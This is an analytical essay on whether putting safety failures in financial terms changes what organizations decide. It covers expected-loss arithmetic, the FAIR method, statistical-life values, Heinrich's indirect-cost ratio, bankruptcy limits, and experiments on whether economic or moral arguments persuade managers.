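# Does Putting Safety Failures in Financial Terms Change What Organizations Decide?

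## What it means to put a safety failure in financial terms

Staff who want money to prevent accidents, data breaches, pollution or violations of the law compete with everyone else for a share of the budget, and many now state the failure they fear as an amount of money. Safety engineers do this for injuries and fires. In computer security, the practice is called cyber risk quantification, and it means estimating how often security incidents will happen and how much they will cost, instead of rating them high, medium or low. Regulators do something similar when they weigh the deaths a rule would prevent against its cost to industry, and AI developers face the same choice when their safety teams ask for staff and computing power. Supporters think the money figure gets organizations to act, while critics think it helps them decide that the harm is cheaper than prevention.

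*Evolving Cyberrisk Practices to Meet Board-level Reporting Needs* (Jones, 2017) presents two versions of a security officer's request for $400,000 for technology to fix a weak control. In the first, the weakness "represents a high level of risk" and the purchase will bring the organization into line with best practice. In the second, the weakness exposes the organization to $22 million of losses a year, and the purchase will cut that to $4 million. Jones expects most executives to find the second version more useful, and it does at least give them something to compare the price with. But the case is invented, and Jones had a stake in the answer. He was chairman of the FAIR Institute, which promotes Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method of quantifying cyber risk, and chief risk scientist at RiskLens, which sold software for it.

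Actual requests for safety spending tend to use rough estimates. For *Bridging the gap between the economic evaluation literature and daily practice*, van Dongen, Tompa and colleagues (2013) interviewed people who run workplace safety at hospitals and long-term care homes in Ontario. One recalled a comparison of perhaps $60,000 a year in injury costs against $10,000 or $12,000 to equip the unit. The same requests to senior management also cited legal duties, the moral case against injuring people and the benefit to patients, so a safety officer seldom has to choose between a dollar figure and other arguments.

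### The terms

Jones's $22 million is a *monetized estimate*, meaning a possible safety failure expressed as an amount of money, usually with a probability. Here the yearly total already includes the probability.

Most such estimates use *expected loss*, which is each possible failure's probability multiplied by its cost, then added together. Estimating those probabilities and costs is the hard part. A warehouse with a 10% yearly chance of a $200,000 fire and a 1% chance of a $5 million one has an expected loss of $20,000 plus $50,000, or $70,000 a year. It will lose nothing in most years and far more than $70,000 in a few, which is one reason managers find the number hard to believe.

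*Private cost* is what a failure costs the organization that causes it, and *social cost* is what it costs everyone. When a hospital injures a nurse, the replacement worker's wages are a private cost; the social cost also includes the nurse's pain. Van Dongen and colleagues found that the Ontario staff generally made their comparisons only from the employer's side. The $60,000 therefore does not include the pain.

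*Time discounting* means counting a future payment as worth less than the same payment today. Professional Safety (2002) explained the idea to safety engineers because finance staff use it to reject projects that pay back too slowly. At 10% a year, a $1 million loss ten years away counts as about $386,000 now. At 50% a year, it counts as about $17,000. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) estimated that small and medium-sized US factories chose among energy-saving projects as if they discounted at 50 to 100%. A factory that treated safety the same way would give almost no weight to an accident ten years away.

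The *value of a statistical life* is the dollar value analysts assign to preventing one expected death in a large population. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. If new guardrails lower the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, they prevent one expected death a year, which the analyst values at $14.2 million, or $142 per driver. The figure is not the value of a particular person's life or the amount a company pays when it causes a death.

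*Cost-benefit discounting*, which is unrelated to time discounting, means deciding to tolerate a harm because its estimated cost is lower than the cost of preventing it. The warehouse owner does this by turning down a sprinkler system that costs $100,000 a year because the expected loss is $70,000.

### Two claims about what the figure does

The first claim is that executives act on information expressed in money. The trade magazine ISHN's *The business of safety* argues that safety staff cannot expect senior managers to learn their terms, so they must justify requests in terms that managers understand. A training slide from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recommends return on investment and net present value for the same purpose. In cybersecurity, the FAIR Institute's *Gartner’s New CRQ Report Signals a Major Milestone*, written by the institute's founder, describes quantification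 as a "common language" for security leaders, executives and boards.

The best argument for the claim comes from Sandman (2005), in *Selling Safety*, and is more about obligation than wording. He argues that managers who accept that preventable accidents waste money have a duty to shareholders to prevent them, while those who call safety a core value can meet that commitment by posting it on a meeting-room wall. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, also thinks workers find the financial argument more believable, because they know a company has to make a profit and tend to discount speeches that deny it.

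The rival claim is that putting safety in financial terms turns a duty into a trade. Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminum company Alcoa from 1987 to 2000, promised to fire the first accountant who asked for the return on a safety investment. Dan Petersen, a well-known writer on safety management, said, "It is a very bad message to say safety is about dollars." ISHN quotes both men. Their remarks reflect a worry that Sandman reports among safety staff, that someone who wants safety because it saves money seems to have no reason to want it when it doesn't.

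People on this side usually cite O'Neill's record. Alcoa's injury rate fell by 90% in those years, and the Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that O'Neill insisted values, not profit, had driven the effort. Yet in an interview with PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, he denied focusing on money and then immediately told "the money story", Alcoa's rise in market value from $4 billion to $36 billion. One company's record during a long stock market boom can't show whether values or money produced the results, and O'Neill evidently saw some use for both.

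Both sides would predict the same decision in Jones's main example, where spending $400,000 removes $18 million of yearly losses. They disagree when prevention costs more than the organization expects to lose, as in another case from Jones's article. If a shortfall in employees' security awareness adds only $5,000 of yearly exposure, Jones writes, the board "would probably decide not to worry about it." Jones counts this as a benefit, since boards should not spend their time on trivial matters. A critic would reply that the $5,000 covers only the organization's own losses, and that the customers whose records leak may lose much more.

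How often safety and profit conflict is an empirical question. Sandman pictures profit as an upside-down U that rises and then falls as safety increases. A company with too little safety loses money to lawsuits, penalties, downtime and staff turnover, and a company with too much spends more than its customers, workers and regulators will reward. Sandman believes that very few companies have passed the most profitable level of safety. If so, they rarely have to choose between safety and profit. But this belief rests on a consultant's experience, and one of the two safety experts who read a draft thought that the savings from safety are usually trivial. The most profitable level of safety also changes with circumstances. Sandman conceded that weaker regulation had, for the time being, reduced the financial case for safety in the United States. The level should also be lower where most of the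 harm falls on outsiders who can't make the company pay.

Keeping money out of the decision also has a drawback. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, and to consider only the costs to industry. The illnesses are as real as before, but they no longer have a figure to set against those costs. O'Neill could leave safety without a figure because he was in charge and treated it as overriding. In an organization whose head does not, a harm without a figure may count as zero. The critics still have a fair point about what figures omit. The review *Effectiveness and economic impact of interventions targeting healthcare personnel* warns that return on investment undervalues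 dignity, fairness and safety culture, and should not dominate decisions.

### Attention, budget, choice and harm

"It works" can mean four things here. Jones's $22 million figure might change the board's attention, so that the weak control gets on the agenda. It might change the budget, so that the officer gets the $400,000. It might change the organization's choice about the danger, such as whether to install the technology or delay a product that depends on the weak control. And it might change the harm that follows, so that intruders steal less. None of these guarantees the next, since a company can, for example, buy a security tool and never switch it on.

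Quantifying risk can often raise awareness without leading to action. Gartner (2023), a research and advisory firm, reported that 62% of organizations using cyber risk quantification cited gains in credibility and awareness of risk, while 36% had achieved "action-based results". The 36% combines reduced risk, saved money and influence on decisions, so it doesn't show how often decisions changed.

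Most research looks only at whether an issue gets attention and budget. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) compared economic and moral arguments that employees made to their managers, and counted an argument as successful when the manager gave the issue time, money, resources or attention. The study is part of the research on "issue selling", which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* places at the earliest stage of change.

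The reason for stopping there is practical. Suppose that one plant in a hundred has a serious accident each year and that a safety program halves the rate. A researcher who follows 100 plants with the program and 100 without it for a year should expect half an accident in the first group and one in the second, which is too few to tell whether the program works.

Organizations rarely do their own cost-benefit analysis after the fact. The Ontario staff told van Dongen and colleagues that they generally didn't, mostly because they lacked the time, money and skill. Published business cases are weak as well. *A systematic review of occupational safety and health business cases (2009)* covered 26 cases. Only three dated from before the decision, and 20 compared injuries or costs before and after with no control group. The analysts generally assumed that injuries or sick leave would fall by 100%,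 although a study of harm would have to measure that reduction.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Field experiments deserve the most trust. Researchers randomly choose which real decision-makers see the financial figure, then compare what the two groups do. It is difficult to randomize what company boards hear about safety, and the closest large experiments studied different people making decisions with different stakes. J-PAL's *The Impact of Energy Efficiency Messaging on Audit Takeup and Investment* describes one in which Hunt Allcott and Michael Greenstone tested information and financial incentives on 101,881 Wisconsin households. The method applies to companies better than the results do, because homeowners don't have shareholders or safety departments.

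Statistical studies of firms come next because they record what real firms did. Anderson and Newell followed 9,034 factories that had received free government energy audits. The projects the auditors recommended cost $7,400 on average and would have paid for themselves in about 1.3 years, and the factories adopted 53% of them. Each factory received several recommendations, so the researchers could compare decisions within the same factory, which makes it believable that quicker paybacks raised adoption. The researchers could not tell how many projects the factories would have adopted without an audit. Kankaanpää, Suhonen and Valtonen (2008), in *Promoting prevention with economic arguments*, used data on more than 6,000 Finnish companies to examine whether preventive health services improve a company's finances. Their findings bear on whether the financial argument for prevention is true,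 but not on whether it persuades companies to act.

Internal documents that lawyers obtain in lawsuits, such as those on the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a fire-prone fuel tank, can establish that a company calculated the financial cost of a safety failure. They can contain the calculation itself, with its date and the names of those who received it. But they are weak evidence of how common such calculations are, because a lawsuit usually requires a victim, and a company that ran the same numbers and then fixed the defect leaves no court file.

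Experiments with hypothetical choices let researchers control the wording of an argument, but they don't reproduce the stakes of a real decision. Mayer and colleagues asked 170 adults to imagine supervising an employee who proposed a green technology. According to Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, the economic argument worked better than the moral one, whereas in the team's surveys of people at work, moral arguments tied to the organization's mission worked best. Mayer suspected that the participants had acted on a belief about how managers ought to think, so the experiment may have measured a stereotype of managers.

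Surveys by sellers of a method deserve the least trust. The FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026), which two companies sponsored, surveyed 400 cyber risk staff, who chose up to three outcomes that risk management had helped with most. Overall, 35% chose greater risk reduction, compared with 52% of those "very successful" with the institute's own method. The institute's summary calls this a "massive 52% success rate" in reducing actual risk, but the survey didn't measure breaches or financial losses. Gartner's numbers are more credible because they are less flattering, but they may rest on a small sample. Its *Benchmarking Cyber-Risk Quantification* (2022) drew on only 51 adopters, so if the 36% comes from that group, it represents about 18 people.

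### A figure that informs and a sum that someone pays

The $22 million figure is an estimate of losses that may come. Jones's board can read it and do nothing without being billed for that amount, and a manager who doubts the estimate can ignore it at no immediate cost.

An insurance premium is a real payment that an employer owes regardless of what anyone believes. Ontario's public insurer uses experience rating, which means it sets an employer's premium by that employer's own record of claims. Employers with better records than their peers get a rebate, and those with worse records pay a surcharge. Fines are real payments too. One of the Ontario interviewees said of safety programs required by law that "the only cost-benefit is that we don't get fined." An internal carbon price is a price per ton of emissions that a company applies to its own decisions. Some companies only enter it on paper,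 while others actually charge their business units.

Studies of "financial arguments" often mix the two. The $60,000 in the Ontario example included compensation costs that the hospital was already paying, and the safety officer added a comparison with the price of the equipment. Anderson and Newell's factories were also paying real energy bills before the audits. The audits added only information, and the factories still turned down nearly half of the projects, many perhaps for good reasons, such as risks and costs that the auditors had not measured.

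Estimates and actual charges also differ in whose losses they can cover. An analyst can include the full social cost in an estimate, counting $14.2 million for each expected death, but no one will collect that amount. A fine or premium is collected, but it covers only the part of the social cost that a legislature, court or insurer has decided to charge the organization.

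## How the money figure is calculated

To put a safety failure in financial terms, an analyst defines the failure, estimates how often it will happen and how much it will cost, multiplies the two, and compares the result with the price of prevention. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $50 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. It could spend $600,000 a year on a safeguard, which the security trade calls a control, to cut the chance to 1%. The control would reduce the expected loss by $500,000 a year, which is less than its price, so the firm rejects it.

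The firm should compare the price with the $500,000 reduction in expected loss, not the whole $1 million, because half of the risk remains after it has paid. The Gordon-Loeb model, a theory of security budgets, sets the maximum a firm should spend even lower. Nearly all of the work and disagreement is in estimating the 2% probability and the $50 million loss.

### Breaking the loss into parts

FAIR, the method that Jones's institute promotes, breaks both numbers into smaller ones that may be easier to estimate. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes the rules for applying it. Under the consortium's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, the analyst starts by describing one specific way a loss could happen, including who or what causes the failure, what it damages, and who owns the damaged asset. "Cyberattack" is too broad, and even a stolen laptop may need separate analyses for the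 hardware and the data on it.

The analyst then estimates how often attacks will succeed. An attacker has to come into contact with the system, decide to act, and succeed. If attackers make four attempts a year on the firm in the example, and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the firm should expect 0.02 successful attacks a year, which is the 2% used in the example. A control that halves the chance of success also halves the 2%. The Open Group advises against breaking the numbers down further than necessary. A firm with good records of its past losses can estimate the frequency directly from those records.

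FAIR divides losses into six categories: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement of assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. It also separates direct losses from those that result when customers, regulators or the press react. The $50 million might consist of $20 million for downtime and repairs and $30 million for lawsuits, fines and departing customers. The analyst gives those reactions a separate probability because they may never happen.

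### From ranges to a loss curve

No analyst knows that the chance is exactly 2% or that the loss is exactly $50 million, so The Open Group asks for ranges. The analyst should be 90% confident that the true value is inside the range, with a 5% chance that it is below and a 5% chance that it is above. The standard includes a test from the writer Douglas Hubbard. The analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value is in the range and a spin of a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying $1,000. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

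A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a frequency and a loss at random from the ranges, works out the total loss for one simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times. A *loss exceedance curve* plots the share of simulated years in which losses exceed each amount. If losses exceed $1 million in one simulated year out of ten, the curve passes through 10% at $1 million.

Widening the range can change the decision even when the median stays the same. Suppose the analyst gives the loss a median of $50 million and a range of $20 million to $125 million, and uses a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of large losses. The average loss is then about $58 million, and the control saves about $580,000 a year, still just short of its price. With a range of $10 million to $250 million around the same median, the average rises to about $81 million and the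 saving to about $810,000, so the firm should buy the control. The average rises because a loss can't go below zero but can go far above the median. An analyst who wants the control approved can therefore get that result by claiming more uncertainty, which is a good reason to ask where the ranges came from.

### Pricing deaths and injuries

If the failure can kill people, the analyst needs to put a monetary value on deaths. Economists usually infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's figure has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million, because the value rises with prices and incomes.

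Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026. The American figure is several times higher. About three quarters of the British figure is "human cost", meaning the loss of life, and the rest is financial, such as lost income and legal costs. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more costs £45,600, and one with a shorter absence costs £1,300. HSE considers these values uncertain and advises analysts to rerun their calculations with different ones.

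In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in April 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. The reversal halved the calculated benefit of preventing a child's death, even though the products were as dangerous as before.

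### Indirect costs and the four-to-one ratio

An accident also costs an employer money that no insurer pays back. In the late 1920s H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company, described these hidden costs to a meeting of actuaries. When a worker is hurt, colleagues stop to help while the employer keeps paying rent and salaries. Tools break, someone has to train a replacement, and orders go unfilled. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich called it "an established truth" that the employer pays at least four dollars for every dollar of compensation to injured workers. The paper refers to "careful research" but gives no data, and Travelers had an interest in showing customers that its prevention work saved them money.

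The Open University's free online course *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* still teaches the ratio, but nobody can now check it against Heinrich's original files. The safety writer Fred Manuele raised this problem in a 2002 book, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*.

Later work has not settled on a fixed ratio. OSHA's *Individual Injury Estimator* uses a sliding scale from a Stanford University study of construction, which puts indirect costs at 4.5 times the direct cost for claims under $3,000 but only 1.1 times for claims of $10,000 or more. The multiplier drops so sharply at $3,000 that a $2,999 claim totals about $16,500 with indirect costs, more than twice the $7,800 total for a $3,000 claim. OSHA warns that the research is limited and that the multiplier varies by employer.

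The ratio of indirect to direct costs depends heavily on what counts as indirect. IRSST, a workplace safety research institute in Quebec, reviewed the literature and found no consensus. In *Economic costs and Predictors of occupation-related Injuries in Ethiopian sugar industries*, indirect costs were 1.9 times direct costs. More than half of the indirect costs came from "presenteeism", the lower output of people who work while unwell, and without it the ratio would be about 0.9. RoSPA's *The Cost of Accidents and Ill-health* cites an HSE estimate that uninsured losses are ten times the cost of insurance. This estimate can't be compared with Heinrich's much lower ratio, because it measures losses against premiums instead of claims.

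Safety staff fall back on ratios because few employers have measurements. Haefeli, Haslam and Haslam (2005) interviewed people at 129 British organizations for *Perceptions of the cost implications of health and safety failures*, and only about a quarter of the organizations had tried to measure what accidents cost them. Forty of the 129 then provided records for periods of 4 to 16 weeks. The 795 accidents they recorded cost £195 on average, and the most expensive, at £20,859, made up about 13% of the total. These figures include only immediate costs, not later liability claims or further sick leave.

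The choice of ratio could easily determine the decision in the example. If the analyst had reached $50 million by taking $10 million in claims and adding four times as much for indirect costs, using OSHA's ratio of 1.1 would reduce the total to $21 million. The control would then save $210,000 a year instead of $500,000. An employer that wants a believable figure should measure its own indirect costs, at least for a sample of accidents.

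### Whose losses count

So far the example has counted only the firm's losses. Suppose the failure would also do $40 million of uncompensated harm to outsiders, roughly the value assigned to three deaths in the United States. Including that harm raises the total cost of the failure to $90 million. With the danger unchanged, the same control now saves $900,000 a year and is well worth $600,000.

FAIR leaves out the $40 million by design. The Open Group instructs analysts to record outsiders' reactions as losses to the organization, but not the harm that caused those reactions. Outsiders' injuries count only to the extent that they can make the firm pay for them. If courts made the firm pay a quarter of the $40 million, its saving would rise to $600,000, exactly the price of the control.

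HSE's figures show how large the gap can be for real injuries, because the agency also estimates what the employer bears.

| Average cost per case in Britain | Society | Employer | Employer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal injury | £2,264,000 | £111,200 | 5% |
| Injury with a week or more off work | £45,600 | £7,800 | 17% |
| Work-related illness with a week or more off work | £51,100 | £10,300 | 20% |

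The employer's share of the cost is smallest when the worker dies, because most of the cost of a death is the lost life, which HSE assigns to the worker. An employer that looked only at its own costs would therefore undervalue preventing deaths even more than preventing injuries. HSE says the figures for a single group are not normally suitable on their own for judging whether a measure benefits society, but a company that asks what accidents cost it will get only the employer's figures.

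### The rare extreme

A second kind of failure might have a 0.1% chance of happening each year and cost $5 billion. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, five times that of the ordinary $50 million failure, although it would happen on average only once in a thousand years.

Leaving out the improbable scenario removes five sixths of the expected loss in this case, but an analyst could easily do so. The Open Group recommends keeping to probable scenarios and avoiding "the speculative, highly improbable ones". This is partly reasonable, because analysts have limited time and there is no end to the disasters they could imagine. Analysts who model AI harm in dollars also have to decide whether to include improbable scenarios.

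An extreme loss can also be missing from the results even when the analyst has included it in the model. With these two failures, about 98% of years have no loss. The loss at the 90th or 95th percentile, a common way to summarize a curve, would therefore be zero, and the loss at the 99th percentile would be $50 million. A simulation of only 1,000 years has a 37% chance of containing no $5 billion loss.

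The average includes the extreme loss, but it depends mostly on the probability of that loss, which is the number the analyst knows least about. If the true chance is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the $5 million becomes $500,000, and no firm has enough history to tell which is right. I don't think any summary number avoids this problem, so the board should see the decision worked out with and without the extreme loss.

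### The ceiling that bankruptcy sets

If a failure causes $5 billion in harm, a firm with $1 billion in assets can lose only that $1 billion before it goes bankrupt. The people it harmed or taxpayers bear the other $4 billion. A 0.1% annual chance of this failure is therefore an expected loss of $1 million a year for the firm, while the total expected harm is $5 million a year.

In law, a party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay what it owes for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the injurer's assets are smaller than the harm. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) concludes that judgment-proof firms are unlikely to choose the level of care, or the scale of operation, that is best for society.

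The ceiling still leaves the firm some reason to prevent a catastrophe. In the example, if the $600,000 control also halved the chance of the $5 billion failure, the firm would save another $500,000 a year, $1 million in all, and would buy it. But the firm would turn down a control that cost $2 million a year and halved only the chance of the catastrophe. That control would prevent $2.5 million a year of expected harm but save the firm only $500,000. The firm has even less reason to buy measures that make the catastrophe smaller. An emergency plan that cut the damage from $5 billion to $2 billion would be worth $3 million a year to society and nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way.

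Managers may care more about bankruptcy than this arithmetic implies. The ordinary failure and the catastrophe each have an expected loss to the firm of $1 million a year, but only the catastrophe would bankrupt the company and end the managers' jobs. That gives managers a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but still no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds $1 billion.

Governments can increase the amount a firm is able to pay in damages by requiring it to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both requirements can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can see how careful the firm is, because otherwise the firm pays the same premium whether or not it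 takes care.

### How much estimates of the same risk vary

The best evidence on reliability comes from a European project in which seven experienced teams analyzed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. The teams' estimates of how often one 10-inch pipe would rupture ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years.

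Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. One team had considered 10 meters of the pipe and others 900 meters, and the teams disagreed about how many hours a year it was in use. After the project gave everyone the same inputs, the highest estimate for that pipe was only about six times the lowest. Across all the accidents, though, most estimates still differed by a factor of 10 to 100. The largest remaining gap, about 14,000-fold, was for the arm that connects ammonia trucks to the plant. It was that large because one team had included several kinds of failure it had no data on and had to guess.

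The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Their estimates of the distance at which ammonia from a ruptured ship's tank could kill 1% of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 meters. The share of the ammonia they assumed would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

The teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. Nearly all of those that calculated probabilities picked the same accidents as most and least likely. This suggests that such estimates are more useful for deciding which danger to deal with first than whether a particular safeguard is worth its price.

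Ranges don't fully solve the problem, because experts make them too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which each team's own margin of error was much smaller than the differences between the teams' best estimates. Those teams were engineers with shared databases of equipment failures. Analysts of cyberattacks have little reason to expect closer agreement, because attackers change their methods.

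How much this matters depends on how far the estimated saving is from the cost. The $600,000 control pays for itself if the yearly chance of failure is above 2.4%, and nobody can reliably tell 2.4% from 2%. The $400,000 purchase in Jones's example would still cover its cost if the analyst's estimate of the saving were 45 times too high.

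## Whether financial arguments persuade managers

Safety staff who have a dollar figure still need a manager to act on it. The experiments so far give little evidence that a financial argument is enough, but they don't show that it fails either. Most are small, and their participants make imaginary decisions. In the one large experiment on real firms, managers received the cost figure in an email that few of them opened.

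### A cost email to small firms in Chile

*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 12,761 small and medium-sized Chilean firms. All belonged to ACHS, a nonprofit that insures employers against workplace accidents and advises them on prevention. An ACHS expert visited each firm between March and July 2013, and the researchers then chose at random what its owner or chief executive would receive the following month.

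About 2,500 of these managers got an email about the cost of accidents. It stated how much an average firm in the same industry would save on insurance if it had no accidents, and how many workdays such a firm lost. It also warned that "hidden costs" might exceed the insurance premium. Other managers got an email comparing their firm's accident rate with the industry's, or a two-page extract from the expert's 30-to-40-page safety plan. In a separate draw, the researchers mailed about 5,000 firms a letter on teamwork and 20 pamphlets for the workers. The pamphlets, titled "Workplace safety is everybody's work", listed up to three of the firm's main risks and directed workers to advice and training.

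The firms that were sent pamphlets had about 15% fewer accidents per worker than the others, and the difference lasted for the 15 months the researchers tracked. These firms also took more training courses on the risks in the pamphlet. The three emails, analyzed together, had no significant effect on accidents or training.

The experiment was a poor test of the cost email, however, because only 19% of the managers who were sent it opened it. An earlier draft, *Barriers to Organizational Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2024), reports that the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect for this email was 0.36 standard deviations. That is about 0.055 accidents per worker a year, which is more than the average firm's total of 0.048. The experiment could therefore have missed the benefit even if every manager who opened the email had eliminated accidents.

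The figure in the email was also weak. ACHS had reservations about "monetizing" accidents, so the researchers used industry averages instead of each firm's own record. They counted only the insurance savings and left out the higher wages that employers pay for dangerous work. The firms already paid premiums that depended partly on their accidents and regularly received reports of their accident levels, so many managers may have learned little from the email.

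The 2024 draft reports that the cost email, when analyzed separately from the other two, led to more accidents. Brahm and colleagues suggest two explanations. Managers who already had a higher cost in mind may have lowered their estimate when they saw the insurance figure alone, or the talk of money may have displaced their concern for their workers. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and when a test is this weak, a surprising result is often a fluke. The main analysis in the 2026 article combines the three emails.

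A cost figure might still help a firm that has another reason to work on safety. In the draft, the pamphlets reduced accidents more at firms whose managers also got the cost email or the extract from the plan. In the published article, the pamphlets' whole effect over 12 months came from firms that also got one of the emails, where accidents fell by about 0.011 per worker. This is hard to believe because only about a quarter of managers opened their email. If the emails only worked when opened, accidents must have fallen by about 0.046 per worker at the firms where managers opened them, which is nearly all of their accidents. Brahm and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

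The reason the pamphlets worked is also unclear. *Is workplace safety everybody's business* (Lafortune, Tessada and Brahm, 2018), the first account of the experiment, credited the information given to workers. The 2024 draft credited informal understandings between managers and workers, and the 2026 article credited collaboration. The package contained all of these, and it came by certified mail, while the cost figure came by email. So the experiment is good evidence that a cheap package aimed at both managers and workers can prevent accidents, but it doesn't show that an appeal to teamwork persuades managers better than an appeal to money.

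Firms with poor safety records did not respond to the pamphlets. Brahm and colleagues think the likely reason is cost, since these firms would have had to pay for many basic improvements first. If they are right, the cost of prevention affects firms' decisions even when nobody has made a financial argument.

### Economic and moral arguments at work

The Chilean managers received standard messages from an insurer, whereas the surveys by Mayer and colleagues cover arguments that employees made to their own managers about social issues such as the environment, health care and poverty. In one survey of 141 working adults, almost half had raised such an issue. According to Michigan Ross, they succeeded most often when they made moral arguments and tied the issue to the organization's mission and values.

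That survey relied on one person's memory of both the argument and the result. A better survey used 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees reported how much they had appealed to values, made a business case or linked the issue to the mission, while the managers rated how persuasive the employee had been and whether the organization had responded. Moral language linked to the mission was again associated with more attention, time and money for the issue. Economic language and unlinked moral language did less well. Mayer thinks an unlinked moral appeal can backfire because it draws attention to how little the issue has to do with the organization's work.

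The stereotype of managers that Mayer suspected may not be the only reason the economic argument worked better in the experiment with 170 adults playing supervisors. Mayer and colleagues found that moral language worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, not by inspiring them to do good. People who imagine supervising a fictional employee at a fictional manufacturer have nobody to let down, so a moral argument should be much less persuasive to them.

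The surveys may also overstate the effect of moral language. Employees chose their own arguments, presumably knowing their managers. Someone who works for a sympathetic manager, or at a charity whose mission already covers the issue, is more likely both to use moral language and to get the money. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled what people read. It also involved a factory buying equipment, which is closer to a typical safety request than a proposal to reduce poverty is.

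Neither kind of study establishes which argument a safety officer should use. The surveys do suggest that the mission matters, and some organizations can easily connect safety to theirs. Preventing injuries to patients is clearly part of a hospital's mission to heal people, while a warehouse company would have a harder time making that connection.

The effect of a financial argument also depends on who hears it. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work* (Mayer, 2016), a set of conference slides, summarizes three studies of how a company's stated reasons for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring. Business reasons had no direct effect overall, but they worked better with white men, while moral reasons worked better with women and minorities. An argument can therefore persuade some managers even when its average effect is near zero. These studies measured hiring, and nobody seems to have checked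 whether managers differ in a similar way over safety.

### Managers who already think responsibility pays

People who make the financial argument usually assume that managers do nothing because they doubt that safety or social responsibility pays. *Most Executives Believe in the Business Case for CSR*, an article extract in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, divides this belief into three assumptions: that most executives don't think responsibility is profitable, that evidence would convince them, and that they would then invest in it. CSR, or corporate social responsibility, here includes safe working conditions as well as environmental and social projects.

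Hafenbradl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-foundations of CSR*, tested the first and third assumptions. In a game, 47 executives learned how a company had performed socially and predicted how it would perform financially. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, executives who idealized the market economy were more likely to expect responsible companies to do well. Two more studies indicated that this ideology caused the belief. IESE Insight's *Social responsibility* adds that the ideology is more common among people who studied business, economics or law, as many senior executives did.

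In the fourth study, of 105 managers and executives, those with this ideology believed more strongly that responsibility pays but were no more willing to invest in it. They also felt less moral outrage about the problems the investments would address. Waeger argues that the weaker outrage offset the effect of the stronger belief on willingness to invest.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review goes further than the study when it concludes that trying to convince company leaders that responsibility pays may be a waste of time. If the two effects cancel, believing that responsibility pays must make managers somewhat more willing to invest, and a manager who came to believe it without losing any outrage might well spend more. A more modest conclusion is that many executives already accept the general claim, so hearing it again will change little.

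Believing that safety pays in general is also different from knowing that a particular guardrail will pay for itself in a year. But even specific savings often fail to persuade managers. The factories in Anderson and Newell's study turned down nearly half of the quick-payback projects recommended to them. Klaus Weber, a management professor quoted in the same article, thinks the problem is often attention and priorities, because executives have many profitable projects to choose from and pursue only a few. He advises bringing them something simple and ready to adopt.

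Sandman describes a safety consulting company that offered to work for a share of the savings, with no fee if there were none. Many senior managers still showed little interest, even though a client who doubted the savings would have risked little beyond staff time. Sandman guesses that the reasons include guilt and ego. Managers who admit that accidents are preventable must also admit that they failed to prevent earlier ones, and people who make deals for a living may think safety is beneath them. Sandman is unsure about this, and a consultant's story about a client's sales is weak evidence. But if guilt is the obstacle, a larger cost estimate could make it worse, because it implies that the manager's past failures also cost more.

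### When the safer choice costs more

INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability* describes an experiment directly relevant to prevention that costs more than it saves. The researchers recruited 210 working people online, slightly more than half of them managers, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched videos and read arguments that sustainability is good for business. Another got arguments that companies have a responsibility to society and nature, and the third got no arguments. Everyone then rated environmental investments that a hypothetical company could make. The investments differed in cost, benefit to the company's reputation and benefit to the environment.

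The business argument did not make people more committed to sustainability. It also did not make them more likely than the responsibility group to support investments that would improve profits and reputation, where the argument should have been most effective. When an investment would lose money and do nothing for the company's reputation, support fell more in the business group than in either of the other groups.

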